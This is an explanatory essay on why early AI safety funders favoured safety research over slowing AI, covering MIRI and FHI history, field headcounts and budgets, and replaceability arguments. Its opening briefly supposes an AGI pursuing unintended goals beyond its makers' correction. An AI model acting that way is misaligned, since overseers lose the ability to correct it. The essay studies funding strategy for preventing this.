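# Neglectedness and marginal-leverage arguments for funding AI safety research over slowing AI

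## What choice did early funders of AI safety face?

The neglectedness argument for AI safety research is that one more person or dollar does more good in safety research than in any attempt to slow AI down, because so few people work on making advanced AI safe and so many work on making it more capable. The argument took shape in the early 2010s among a few donors, researchers and forum writers. AI safety research, which people at the time often called Friendly AI research, aims to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend and not cause a catastrophe. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety.

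### The worry, and two ways to act on it

The worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Because that work includes designing AI, an AGI could help design a better successor, which could do the same. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fundraising appeal for gifts made before 20 January 2011. If the resulting system pursued something its makers had not intended, they might get no chance to correct it. People in this debate call that an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

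The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives one reason to expect a bad outcome from AGI. A Friendly AI needs both AGI and a theory of how to make it friendly, while an unfriendly one needs only AGI. Progress towards AGI therefore brings unfriendly AI closer unless someone also develops that theory.

Someone who accepted all this and had money to give or a career to choose could support safety research or try to slow AI. In 2011, supporting safety research mostly meant paying for people's time, and one forum writer put the full cost of a graduate student at about $100,000 a year. Slowing AI covers any deliberate reduction in the pace of capabilities research, from persuading one researcher to leave the field to halting the research by treaty.

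### The people and organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. In its first decade, the institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, taught classes on clear thinking, and did some research. For the 2011 appeal, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile app startup, offered to match gifts up to a total of $125,000.

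In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It chose a bland name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or partisan (MIRI 2013). By then it had also handed its classes to a sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and kept only the research. A gift to MIRI in 2013 therefore went much more exclusively to safety research than a gift to the Singularity Institute had in 2010.

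The academic wing was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on existential risk. FHI needed donors even with university backing. In a 2011 forum thread, one of its researchers explained that without enough private money, the institute had to chase academic grants, which pushed it into work less relevant to its main concerns. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes this history as its "rise and fall". In a closing statement, FHI noted that leading AI labs and government agencies now pursued topics that had once barely survived at the edge of one philosophy department.

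Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky helped start, and a good deal of it is in comment threads rather than papers. Many of the participants belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

GiveWell researches charities and recommends the ones where an extra donation would do the most good. In May 2012 its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, published a critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. It included a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute and had read a draft. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence as an organisation, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. A donor in 2012 could fully accept the worry about AGI and still be unsure where to give.

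Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It started funding AI safety in 2015, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million.

80,000 Hours, founded in 2011 by Oxford students Ben Todd and Will MacAskill, gives career advice to people who want to do good. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and has put most of its effort there since early 2025. Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. The two compare causes using a method that Open Philanthropy created and 80,000 Hours developed further with FHI staff. Agreement among these organizations that a cause is promising is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones would be.

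### Neglectedness and the next dollar

All of these groups ask what the *next* unit of help would do, which can differ a lot from what the average unit does. Suppose a charity cooks meals for a town. Its tenth volunteer may let it open on a second evening, but its ten-thousandth has almost nothing to add. The average volunteer's contribution can still look fine, because the ten thousand may do a great deal of good between them. Economists call the value of the next unit the marginal return. According to the effective altruism primer *EA Concept*, GiveWell applies the same test to money, asking how much good the next donation will do rather than the average one.

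Neglectedness is the usual shortcut for guessing that marginal return, because people tend to take the best opportunities first and leave the rest to those who come later. The EA Forum defines it as the amount of resources currently allocated to solving a problem, so a more neglected problem has fewer resources.

Measures of neglectedness differ in which resources they count. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* counts all the people or dollars dedicated to a problem, while Coefficient Giving (2025) counts only philanthropic money. An AI company's spending on its own safety team therefore makes the problem less neglected by the first measure but not by the second. The choice of measure hardly mattered when nearly all safety work depended on donations, but it matters once companies hire safety researchers themselves.

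Using neglectedness as a shortcut has known weaknesses. A problem can be neglected for a good reason, such as nobody knowing how to make progress on it, and then its neglect is no reason to fund it. A problem can also be so neglected that the first people to work on it have to build everything from scratch. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that returns can rise with effort while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and the AI safety field of the early 2010s was very likely below that number. If returns were still rising, the second researcher might have been worth more than the first, and the small number of researchers would have been a poor guide to what the next one could achieve.

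*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 LessWrong post, describes an evening at a workshop spent estimating how much existential risk a donated dollar could remove. The participants assumed that one AI researcher, drawn at random from the field, would have the decisive insight that led to AGI, and that humanity would survive only if that researcher took safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10% and guessed that a hundred good journal papers on safety would win over 30% of the researchers who currently ignored it. At $100,000 a paper, $10 million would cut the risk by three percentage points, or three billionths per dollar. The post converted this to a little over two lives saved per dollar, counting only people alive at the time, but the correct figure is 21, since the world population was about seven billion. The post concluded that the field was "very far from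 the realm of diminishing returns."

The author doubted so large a number, and the commenters doubted it more. Despite the title, the calculation gives an average effect per paper, because it spreads the effect of a hundred papers evenly across all of them. One reader asked what the eleventh paper could add once ten had told people to be careful. Another pointed out that care slows projects down, so reckless projects are more likely to finish first, and the model's random draw overstates the careful projects' chances.

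Yudkowsky objected that worrying about safety does not give researchers the ability to build a safe AGI, which might need quite different methods from the ones they already used. He thought persuasion might at most get many of them to retire, and that it is far harder to talk someone out of an idea they love than to get them to look concerned. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that the main benefit of persuading mainstream researchers was that some of them might start doing safety research themselves.

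### Differential progress

Retirement and recruitment can both improve the odds because they change how far safety work has got by the time AGI arrives. In 2012, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon named this idea differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Differential technological development is the special case that concerns technologies. Here, "differential progress" covers both.

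Differential progress is defined by relative speed, so it doesn't require anyone to slow down. It happens if safety research doubles while capabilities research continues at its usual pace, or if capabilities research halves while safety research holds steady. The principle therefore does not tell a donor which of the two to fund. The neglectedness argument is an attempt to settle that question by comparing the cost of changing each pace.

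MIRI's case for research, published in June 2013, shows how an argument could favour research without first considering whether to slow AI. It relied on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most, in expectation, is the long-run path of humanity's descendants. Beckstead suggested a compact version of the reasoning, without necessarily endorsing it. In this version, roughly speaking, the long-run future is all that matters, and it depends more on how machine intelligence unfolds than on anything else. There is therefore a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold better. Friendly AI research is the most promising such project, so the presumption favours doing it.

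The weak step is the claim that Friendly AI research is the most promising project, which MIRI itself called the most dubious and least explored premise. It also listed other projects that might turn out better, including research into AI strategy, better technological forecasting, improving science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality. The list doesn't name slowing AI. MIRI may have meant to include it under the "many others" at the end, but more likely left it out because the post also assumes that machine superintelligence is "probably inevitable". Someone who believes that may see a slowdown as postponing the problem.

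But even if superintelligence is inevitable, delaying it may be quite valuable because it would give safety researchers more time to finish their work. Inevitability alone does not show that an extra year is worth less than an extra researcher.

### Two versions of the claim

People who say that research is better than slowing AI can mean different things by "slowing AI", and one meaning makes their claim much easier to defend than the other.

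The one-for-one version compares adding one person to safety research with removing one from capabilities research. A graduate deciding between the two fields faces this choice, as does a donor who could either fund a safety researcher or spend the money persuading an AI researcher to quit. The comparison depends almost entirely on neglectedness, since adding one person to a tiny group changes it by a much larger fraction than removing one person from a huge group. The main counterargument is that the particular person leaving is unusual, such as the one who would have had the decisive insight in the 2011 model.

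The whole-field version of the argument compares adding one safety researcher with slowing capabilities research everywhere, through regulation, a treaty or an agreement among the leading developers. Neglectedness does much less to decide this comparison, because a slowdown gives every safety researcher more time. The value of a slowdown therefore grows with the size of the safety field, while the value of adding one more researcher tends to shrink. Few people would doubt that halting capabilities research everywhere for a decade would do more than hiring one safety researcher for a year.

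Donors can't simply buy a halt to AI development, but they can fund another advocate or policy paper, with some small chance of causing a slowdown or making it longer. A fair test compares one more safety researcher with one more person working for a slowdown, and discounts the value of the slowdown by the odds of success. Comparing a certain researcher with a certain slowdown overstates the case for slowing. It is equally misleading to assume that slowing can achieve no more than getting a single capabilities researcher to quit.

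## How many people worked on AI safety in the early 2010s?

In 2014, probably between six and ten people in the world were working seriously on how to keep a superintelligent machine under control. The two institutes that did almost all of this work together spent $1.75 million that year. The rest of AI had thousands of researchers, or a quarter of a million by the broadest count. The safety figures are rough but reasonably consistent once you account for who each one includes. The figures for the rest of AI are much harder to reconcile.

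### The safety researchers

The smallest figure dates from 2011. In a comment under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, Carl Shulman, who had written about AI with Nick Bostrom, wrote that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI team "currently consists of 2 people", Yudkowsky himself and Marcello Herreshoff. The figure covers only that team, which aimed to design and eventually build a Friendly AI. Shulman thought that most of its chance of success, whatever that was, would come from recruiting more strong researchers.

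A count of two is too low for everyone thinking hard about AI risk in 2011, since it leaves out Shulman and Bostrom. Counting everyone on the Singularity Institute's payroll would overstate the number of technical safety researchers, because its staff also ran classes and, as a MIRI participant recalled in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), did strategy research and community-building. Someone could have worked there full time in 2011 without doing any technical research on safe AI.

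The 2011 thread also has a progress report on a set of papers that the institute planned the year before. One had come out at a conference on AGI, and another at a conference on computing and philosophy. A paper on containing a superintelligence still needed a new venue after its conference fell through. A paper on philanthropy and AI risk had gone to an outside author who never delivered it, and then to a second author who had not finished. According to the report, much of the delay came from overoptimism about how easily skilled people could make progress on these topics. If that is right, skilled people were scarcer than money, and the estimate in the post that $100,000 would buy a really good paper was probably too hopeful.

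Bostrom's figures come from interviews around the release of his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. He used the term "control problem" for the problem of making sure that a superintelligent machine acts in line with human values. "There are maybe six people working full time on this AI control problem," he told Kathleen Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. He gave the journalist James Pallister the same number in an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website, adding that it was hard to estimate exactly. The second interview doesn't confirm the first, since both report Bostrom's own estimate. But he ran one of the two institutes in question and would have known most of the people by name.

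In September 2014, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence odds and ends IV* that the number of researchers working seriously on the control problem was barely in the two digits, if it reached them at all. Bostrom's count of six covered full-time workers, while Haggstrom's "seriously" could include people with other jobs, so both estimates can be right.

Counting everyone at an institute instead of individual safety researchers gives a larger number. In the *Financial Times* article *Artificial intelligence*, Thornhill (2016) described a "dozen or so" mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and engineers at the Future of Humanity Institute, who also studied meteor strikes, nuclear winter and extraterrestrial threats. Counting all of them as safety researchers would have more than doubled Bostrom's total.

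Bostrom told Pallister that academics stayed away from the subject for a long time because it had a reputation for attracting "crackpots or crazies". He also told Thornhill that critics of his book fell into two camps, neither of which saw any need to work on the control problem. One thought that the problem was easy or would never arise, and the other thought that controlling a superintelligence was impossible.

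A donor is likely to achieve more by funding a problem that people avoid out of embarrassment than one they avoid because it is hopeless. Bostrom's account suggests that people avoided AI safety mostly out of embarrassment, but he was not a neutral observer, and the second camp did think the problem was hopeless.

Headcounts also don't measure ability. In a footnote in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that the people seriously interested in the control problem seemed to come disproportionately from "one extreme end of the intelligence distribution", though he allowed that the impression might have other explanations. He expected "mediocrities and cranks" to flood in if the field became fashionable. Haggstrom enjoyed the dry humour but thought Bostrom meant every word. If Bostrom was right, six people were doing more than six average researchers would have done, and later recruits would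 probably have added less on average than the first six.

### What the field spent

Money is easier to track than people, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) has the most careful funding series for these years. It adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, as far as possible counting money when organisations spent it rather than when donors promised it. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It forecasts $10.5 million for 2017, but describes this as a very loose guess.

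In 2014 nearly all AI safety spending was at FHI and MIRI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit safety programme, many of them thanks to grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. Companies had also begun to hire. In Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), Bostrom called the field "tiny but burgeoning". He wanted to expand it early partly so that top minds would be in place by the time the problem became clearer.

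Spending nearly quadrupled in two years, but the amount of research almost certainly grew by less. Several key people moved from MIRI and FHI to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers. The author assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, so such a move could raise a researcher's cost on paper about tenfold without adding anyone to the field.

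According to the same source, MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived at the end of the year. The source's estimate for OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, was between 0.5 and 1.5. Together, the four organisations had about a dozen technical safety researchers, not counting academics on grants. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a later forum post, quotes a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe.

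The budgets also allow a rough check on Bostrom's figure of six. MIRI's 2016 budget was $1.75 million, the same as the whole field's spending in 2014. With seven research fellows, that was $250,000 each, including all other costs. At that rate, the 2014 total would have paid for seven researchers. The match with Bostrom's figure is partly luck, since about half of the 2014 work was FHI's, and FHI mostly studied humanity's long-run strategy and did little technical research. Still, a budget that size could not have supported fifty full-time researchers.

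In 2016 Bostrom described driving into a random city past large company buildings, where people might be designing a publicity campaign for a razor blade. He said that any one of those companies had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety. His comparison holds even for a firm with 70 employees who cost $100,000 each. Such a firm spends $7 million a year, more than the $6.56 million that safety organisations spent in 2016.

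### Papers on extinction and papers on beetles

Bostrom's other well-known comparison, which has less to do with AI, is a chart he published in 2013 showing more academic papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* reported his complaint that the academic literature had far too many papers on "less-important topics" like dung beetles.

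*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) found that the comparison mostly held up on Google Scholar. On 4 February 2019, a search for papers since 2018 found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the human extinction count to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180.

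Excluding bare citations cut the number of beetle results to 1,080, fewer than for extinction. But the author then read a sample of the results from each search. The beetle papers were all about beetles, while many of the extinction results had nothing to do with existential risk, so beetles still had more relevant papers.

The chart is weak evidence on AI safety and can't show how many people worked on it. It covers every way humanity might die out, and it counts journal papers, when much of the early thinking about AI risk appeared on forums and institute websites. It does support the broader claim that academia paid little attention to extinction.

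### The size of the AI field

Around January 2014, MIRI tried to measure the size of the rest of the AI field in a blog post that Jonah Sinick co-wrote and that described the results as "quick and dirty". One aim was to forecast progress, which the number of researchers and amount of funding should predict better than calendar time does. Another was to find out whether a few funders or research groups accounted for most AI research, because persuading them might make the whole field take long-term consequences more seriously.

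By most measures, AI was about a tenth of computer science. It had 8% of the journals, about 10% of the leading conferences and publications, and 13% of the Turing Awards, the main prize in computing. These shares are more reliable than the underlying counts, because whatever inflates the count for AI probably inflates the count for computer science too. But the neglectedness argument depends on the counts, and sources disagree widely about them.

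The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society had about 7,000 members, the International Neural Network Society had more than 2,000, and the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group had more than 1,000. Microsoft Academic Search, an index of papers, listed 260,000 authors under artificial intelligence.

A society's membership count leaves out the many working researchers who never join and includes some members who do no research. An index of authors includes anyone with a paper under the heading, including students who published once and left, and people who mainly worked on something else. It also counts people twice when they publish under more than one heading, which is probably part of why AI's share of computer science authors rises from 16% to 39% when machine learning, computer vision and language processing are added. Sinick cautions that author numbers track the amount of research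 less well than publication counts do.

Two other figures in the post give an intermediate estimate. The United States had 26,700 computer and information science researchers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If a tenth of them worked on AI, the country had about 2,700 AI researchers. This is only a guess, but it is limited to people with research jobs, unlike the figures from the societies and the index.

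The money figure is also partly a guess. In 2011 the US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds academic research, received $636 million for computer science. Of this, $169 million went to a division with three programmes, one called Robust Intelligence. Sinick and his co-author assumed that each programme got a third, which gives $56 million for Robust Intelligence. They left out the military research agencies, companies such as Google and Microsoft, and every funder outside the United States, so the true total for AI was much larger.

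Setting these figures against Bostrom's six researchers, or against the $1.75 million that the safety field spent in 2014, gives the following ratios.

| What stands for the rest of AI | Amount | Ratio to the safety field |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence programme, 2011 | $56 million | 32 to 1 |
| ACM's AI group | more than 1,000 people | about 170 to 1 |
| International Neural Network Society | more than 2,000 people | about 330 to 1 |
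| A tenth of US computer science researchers | about 2,700 people | about 450 to 1 |
| IEEE Computational Intelligence Society | about 7,000 people | about 1,200 to 1 |
| Authors listed under AI | 260,000 people | about 43,000 to 1 |

The first and last rows are the least useful, because a single programme at one agency is a small part of what the world spent on AI, and the author list includes many people who were not doing AI research in 2014. A fair reading of the other rows is a ratio of between a few hundred and a few thousand to one.

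### Choosing what to count

All of these ratios are based on the debatable assumptions that all AI research pushes towards AGI and that safety research is whatever the people worried about AGI were doing.

On the safety side, the 2017 spending series leaves out ordinary computer science that might turn out to help. Its author gives verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires), control, auditing and transparency as examples. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* adds robustness, meaning work on systems that don't break when their inputs are noisy. It also proposes a formula for the share of all AI research that bears on controlling an AGI:

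relevant share = (C × CS + S) × SL

C is the share of AI research that is capabilities work, and CS is the fraction of that work that also makes present-day systems safer. S is the share of AI research that is safety work on present-day systems. SL is the fraction of present-day safety work that would carry over to an AGI.

Nobody measured these quantities in 2014, so the values here are only illustrative. If C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or about 45 of the IEEE society's 7,000 members. The post assumes that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, so those 45 are equivalent to nine. Adding them to Bostrom's six makes 15, which lowers the ratio from about 1,200 to one to about 470 to one.

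The result depends most on SL, because it multiplies everything else. If only 1% of present-day safety work carries over, academics add less than one researcher. If all of it does, they add about 91, and the ratio is still about 70 to one. With inputs like these, counting academics could make the safety field many times larger than Bostrom's count, but it would still be far smaller than the AI field.

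There is a real case for a high SL. One of the post's examples of useful academic work is TAMER, a 2009 method in which a person trains a software agent by giving it feedback. It is an early relative of the human-feedback training that chatbot developers now use, and a headcount of six leaves it out.

Commenters on the post were mostly sceptical, and people still have the same argument about today's much larger field. One thought that making AGI safe probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to solve other problems will rarely help with the hardest parts. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well-resourced just because many academics study animals.

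The opposite adjustment is to count only capabilities research that aimed at AGI. If one in a hundred of the IEEE society's members was trying to build AGI, there were 70 of them, or about 12 for each of Bostrom's six. If it was one in a thousand, there were seven, and the two sides were about equal. In that case, talking one person out of AGI research would shrink that side by about the same fraction as one new safety researcher would grow the other. The one-for-one version of the neglectedness argument therefore depends on the broad count of capabilities research, or something close to it.

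The broad count is probably the better one, because a researcher can bring AGI closer without meaning to. Many of the people whose neural network research led to today's most capable AI systems wanted better image recognition or translation, and a count of only those aiming for AGI would leave them out. It was also hard to tell in advance which line of work would matter. MIRI's 2014 research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that now dominates AI. If the safety count included only people working on the kind of system that was later built, the 2014 figure would be smaller than six, and possibly close to zero.

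## Who argued that research beat slowing AI, and how strongly?

Nobody argued in the main texts written between 2008 and 2014 that one more safety researcher does more good than any slowdown people could realistically bring about, even though there were only a handful of safety researchers and thousands of others. Yudkowsky came closest. He argued that slowing a technology takes a mass political movement while a small group can do research on its own, and later that talking individual AI researchers out of their work would gain very little time. Most other writers argued only that research was worth funding, which leaves open whether slowing AI would be better.

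### What a small group can do alone

Yudkowsky (2008) made the first version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature or a country's voters, but can survive a few refusals. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

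He wrote that speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while "slowing down a dangerous technology is a difficult majoritarian ...". Halting a dangerous technology altogether tends to need unanimity, which he considered impossible.

He preferred local strategies because he thought raising $100 million, though hard, was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. A political movement takes decades and depends on luck and on how ready the public already is to listen. History books make movements look more successful than they are because they leave out the great majority that failed. He advised anyone unwilling to spend a whole life on a majoritarian strategy not to bother, and warned that "just one life devoted won't be enough, either."

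This argument depends on how hard politics is rather than on how neglected safety research is, so it would work just as well if ten thousand people were doing that research. It also compares a research budget with a complete political victory, so it is little help in judging what $100 million of advocacy might achieve short of that.

The local strategy works only if there is what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. His example was *Homo sapiens*, which ended up with all the technology because it crossed such a threshold slightly ahead of its relatives. If AI works the same way, one team has to get Friendly AI right only once, but it has to do so on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

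Yudkowsky thought a majoritarian strategy might be enough if a badly built AI could do only limited damage. He suggested laws that would make researchers report publicly how they keep their systems friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause harm. He considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely, though he declined to give a narrow estimate, and he expected the technical work to be useful whether or not they happened.

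The first-mover effect also makes delay more valuable, which the chapter doesn't discuss at length. If the safe team has to finish before every careless team, anything that slows the careless teams helps it. Yudkowsky's case against slowing therefore depends on slowing being infeasible, and it weakens wherever some slowdown is possible.

He also didn't entirely dismiss slowing. He recommended considering how much people can actually speed up or slow down each technology, and which ones they would like to see first. He wanted Friendly AI to come before molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). A successful Friendly AI would help people cope with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would give AI builders enormous computers without making friendliness any easier. This argument gives some reason to hurry Friendly AI but not AI in general.

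Yudkowsky also considered whether people should hold off on Friendly AI until biologically enhanced humans could take over the problem. He rejected this because waiting would be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement, while little would be lost by working on Friendly AI if AI turned out to be harder. This is a good argument against pausing safety research, but it has no bearing on whether capabilities researchers should pause.

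### Treaties, bans and the missing advocates

Two years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) discussed a global slowdown in a few lines of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, had suggested worldwide restrictions on dangerous technologies. The paper argued that well-designed AI could bring benefits as large as the risks, such as eradicating disease, and that those benefits and AI's competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. The Singularity Institute had therefore made Friendly AI its primary approach.

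That "therefore" skips a step, because a treaty that some countries cheat on may still slow the field. The paper doesn't estimate how much delay such a treaty would cause or what research would achieve for the same effort. The research programmes it proposed included methods for international cooperation on AI and for avoiding an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. It treated coordination as a subject for research and not yet for campaigning.

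Muehlhauser listed the options more fully in his 2012 guide *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* It names nine kinds of direct work, including safe AGI research, ways of confining an AGI, regulating AGI development, and banning work on AGI and faster hardware. He doubted that supporters of a ban "could overcome the economic and military incentives" for continuing. He took no position on regulation but named writers on each side. He also warned that most researchers in the field were unsure which interventions would help most, and so were concentrating on strategy.

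Some of the writers he cited opposed slowing for a different reason. Ben Goertzel, who helped run a conference on AGI, and his co-author Pitt argued that AGI would be safest if it arrived sooner. They thought practical work was advancing too slowly to get ahead of the ethics. They would therefore have seen a slowdown as a mistake even if it were easy to arrange.

Muehlhauser added that he knew of no group pushing for regulation of AGI or for a ban. At least two organisations were working on safety research, so slowing AI was then the more neglected option if you measure neglectedness by the number of organisations at work on something. The usual neglectedness argument reaches the opposite conclusion because it is based on the thousands of researchers a slowdown would have to affect, not the people trying to bring one about. Both measures have some merit. The absence of advocates could mean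 that the first one would find easy opportunities, or that everyone who had looked at the problem had given up. Muehlhauser's remark about incentives suggests that he leaned towards the second, more pessimistic reading, at least for bans.

The most helpful comparison would have been with the estimated effect of a dollar spent on advocacy. In 2011, a reader of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* asked whether anyone had made such an estimate for "pushing for world-wide safety regulations on AI research". The respondent gave no figures, but cited American export controls on cryptography as the nearest precedent, predicted that governments would continue to promote AI, and noted that nobody seemed to have proposed a serious ban.

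### Estimates of what a gift was worth

The early calculations all came from the research side. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon, then one of the Singularity Institute's newest researchers, gave a talk subtitled "A back-of-the-envelope calculation". A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, reported that she put the risk from AI at 7%, apparently meaning the chance of the world ending, and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. Together, those figures imply 490 million expected deaths. She then gave a value in dollars, and ended by urging people to think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks and to fund AI research and the institute. The blogger thought the numbers were silly.

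Even if you accept the 7%, the calculation can't show that research is better than slowing AI. The 490 million lives are at stake whichever way someone reduces the risk, so they raise the value of research and of a slowdown equally. Only the cost of reducing the risk each way could make one better than the other, and the blogger doesn't discuss those costs.

In her other talk at the summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon came closer to giving a reason for choosing research. She compared controlling an intelligence explosion already under way to controlling an atomic bomb as it explodes, so people would have to decide beforehand what kind of AI would start the intelligence explosion. She thought they could make gradual progress on this through moral psychology and theoretical computer science.

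A LessWrong user inspired by her estimate made a different one in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. The user gave a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is conceptually clean and AI arrives fast, and a 60% chance to one where intelligence is messy and progress is slow. After allowing for the odds that present work would help, the user found the two worlds about equally important, but they called for different actions. Working on the friendliness of clean AI while discouraging work and discussion on messy AI would leave people less prepared for the messy world, so a gift to the Singularity Institute would do some harm there. The AI systems that companies built by training large neural networks look much more like the messy kind.

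The 2011 post on safety culture went furthest with numbers. It multiplies the risk from AI (A) by the fraction of researchers that a hundred good papers would persuade (R), then divides by the cost of those papers, with C as the cost of each:

reduction in risk per dollar = (A × R) / (100 × C)

With a 10% risk and the post's other inputs, the corrected result is 21 lives per dollar. The author argued that the papers would be an extraordinarily good use of money unless some further penalty cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, and couldn't find one. With the calculation corrected, the penalty would have to be a factor of about ten thousand to bring the result down to the same level.

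One commenter replied that the 10% risk was the weak point because the post gave no argument for it, and asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.000001%. At that probability, the formula gives about $480,000 per life, and the commenter's alternative of building wells in Africa would be more cost-effective. The estimate depends on a probability that nobody could measure, so the post shows only what follows from a 10% risk.

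A commenter familiar with the workshop said that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that it wasn't the Singularity Institute's. By the commenter's own estimate, convincing 30% of AI researchers that the risk mattered would raise the chance of survival by much less than 30%, partly because other people's decisions also count.

### The next person in line

Yudkowsky's objection to the model was more fundamental, and it has lasted better than the model. He argued that even if persuasion led the person who would have built the first dangerous AGI to retire or work on safety instead, someone else would then be first in line, and persuading that person would leave a third. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of spades turns up, unless the people working on "the ace of hearts", a Friendly AI, finish their harder job first. He had used much the same image in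 2008 against strategies that depend on every AI project cooperating. In 2011 he concluded, "All academic persuasion does is buy time, and not very much of that".

People now call this a replaceability argument, because the effect of removing someone depends on how soon a replacement does the same thing. Shulman similarly concluded in the same thread that if concerned researchers drop risky projects for safer ones, the result is only "a modest expected delay until someone unconcerned succeeds", unless almost all researchers are concerned.

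A made-up example shows why "almost all" matters. Suppose a hundred independent projects would each reach AGI at some random moment in the next fifty years. On average, the first gets there after about six months. If thirty drop out, matching the post's 30%, the average wait rises to about eight and a half months, a delay of two and a half months. The delay is about six months if fifty drop out, four years if ninety do, and about 24 years if only one project is left. Real projects aren't independent, since their researchers read each other's papers and move between projects, which probably makes the delay from any one departure even shorter.

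Persuading the leading AGI project to stop would cause a longer delay if that project had a large lead. Shulman pointed out that the first five nuclear powers got the bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, at intervals of three to eight years. If AGI development were like that, persuading the leading project to stop could delay AGI by several years. But he noted that near-simultaneous discovery is common in science and technology. In 2011 nobody knew which project would lead, which made it hard to choose whom to persuade.

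A commenter, GuySrinivasan, tried to quantify the objection. He gave a 1% chance that nobody else would have the persuaded researcher's insight before Friendly AI was ready, and a 10% chance that a rival would have even odds of getting it in time to win. He gave the remaining 89% to the case where others would soon have the same insight. In that case, he guessed, persuading the first researcher would save a couple of years, the next two a year each, and the rest a few months, out of about fifty years.

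He valued the three cases at 0.02, 0.065 and 0.048 of the original model's estimated benefit, or 0.133 altogether. The first value must be too high, because a case with a 1% chance can't contribute more than 0.01, but correcting it changes little. He then allowed a 35% chance that Friendly AI was either impossible or so much harder than AGI that a short delay wouldn't help, which reduced the total to about 0.09.

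His other deduction was for researchers who care about safety and still fail. He guessed that 2% of the persuaded researchers would have a 50% chance of handling their discovery safely, 10% would have a 10% chance, and the rest would have about a 1% chance, for an average of about 3%. Together the two deductions cut the estimate by a factor of about 350, to roughly 0.06 lives per dollar, or $17 a life. Another commenter took the episode as a warning that a simple model by clever people can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

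So even after very large cuts, persuasion still looked cheap on these assumptions. The replaceability argument shows that persuading individuals does much less than it first appears to, but not that the money would do more good if spent on research, because nobody in the thread ran the same numbers for a Friendly AI team. Shulman noticed this, and thought that many of the assumptions that made persuasion look good also made the Singularity Institute look more likely to build a safe AI with its own team.

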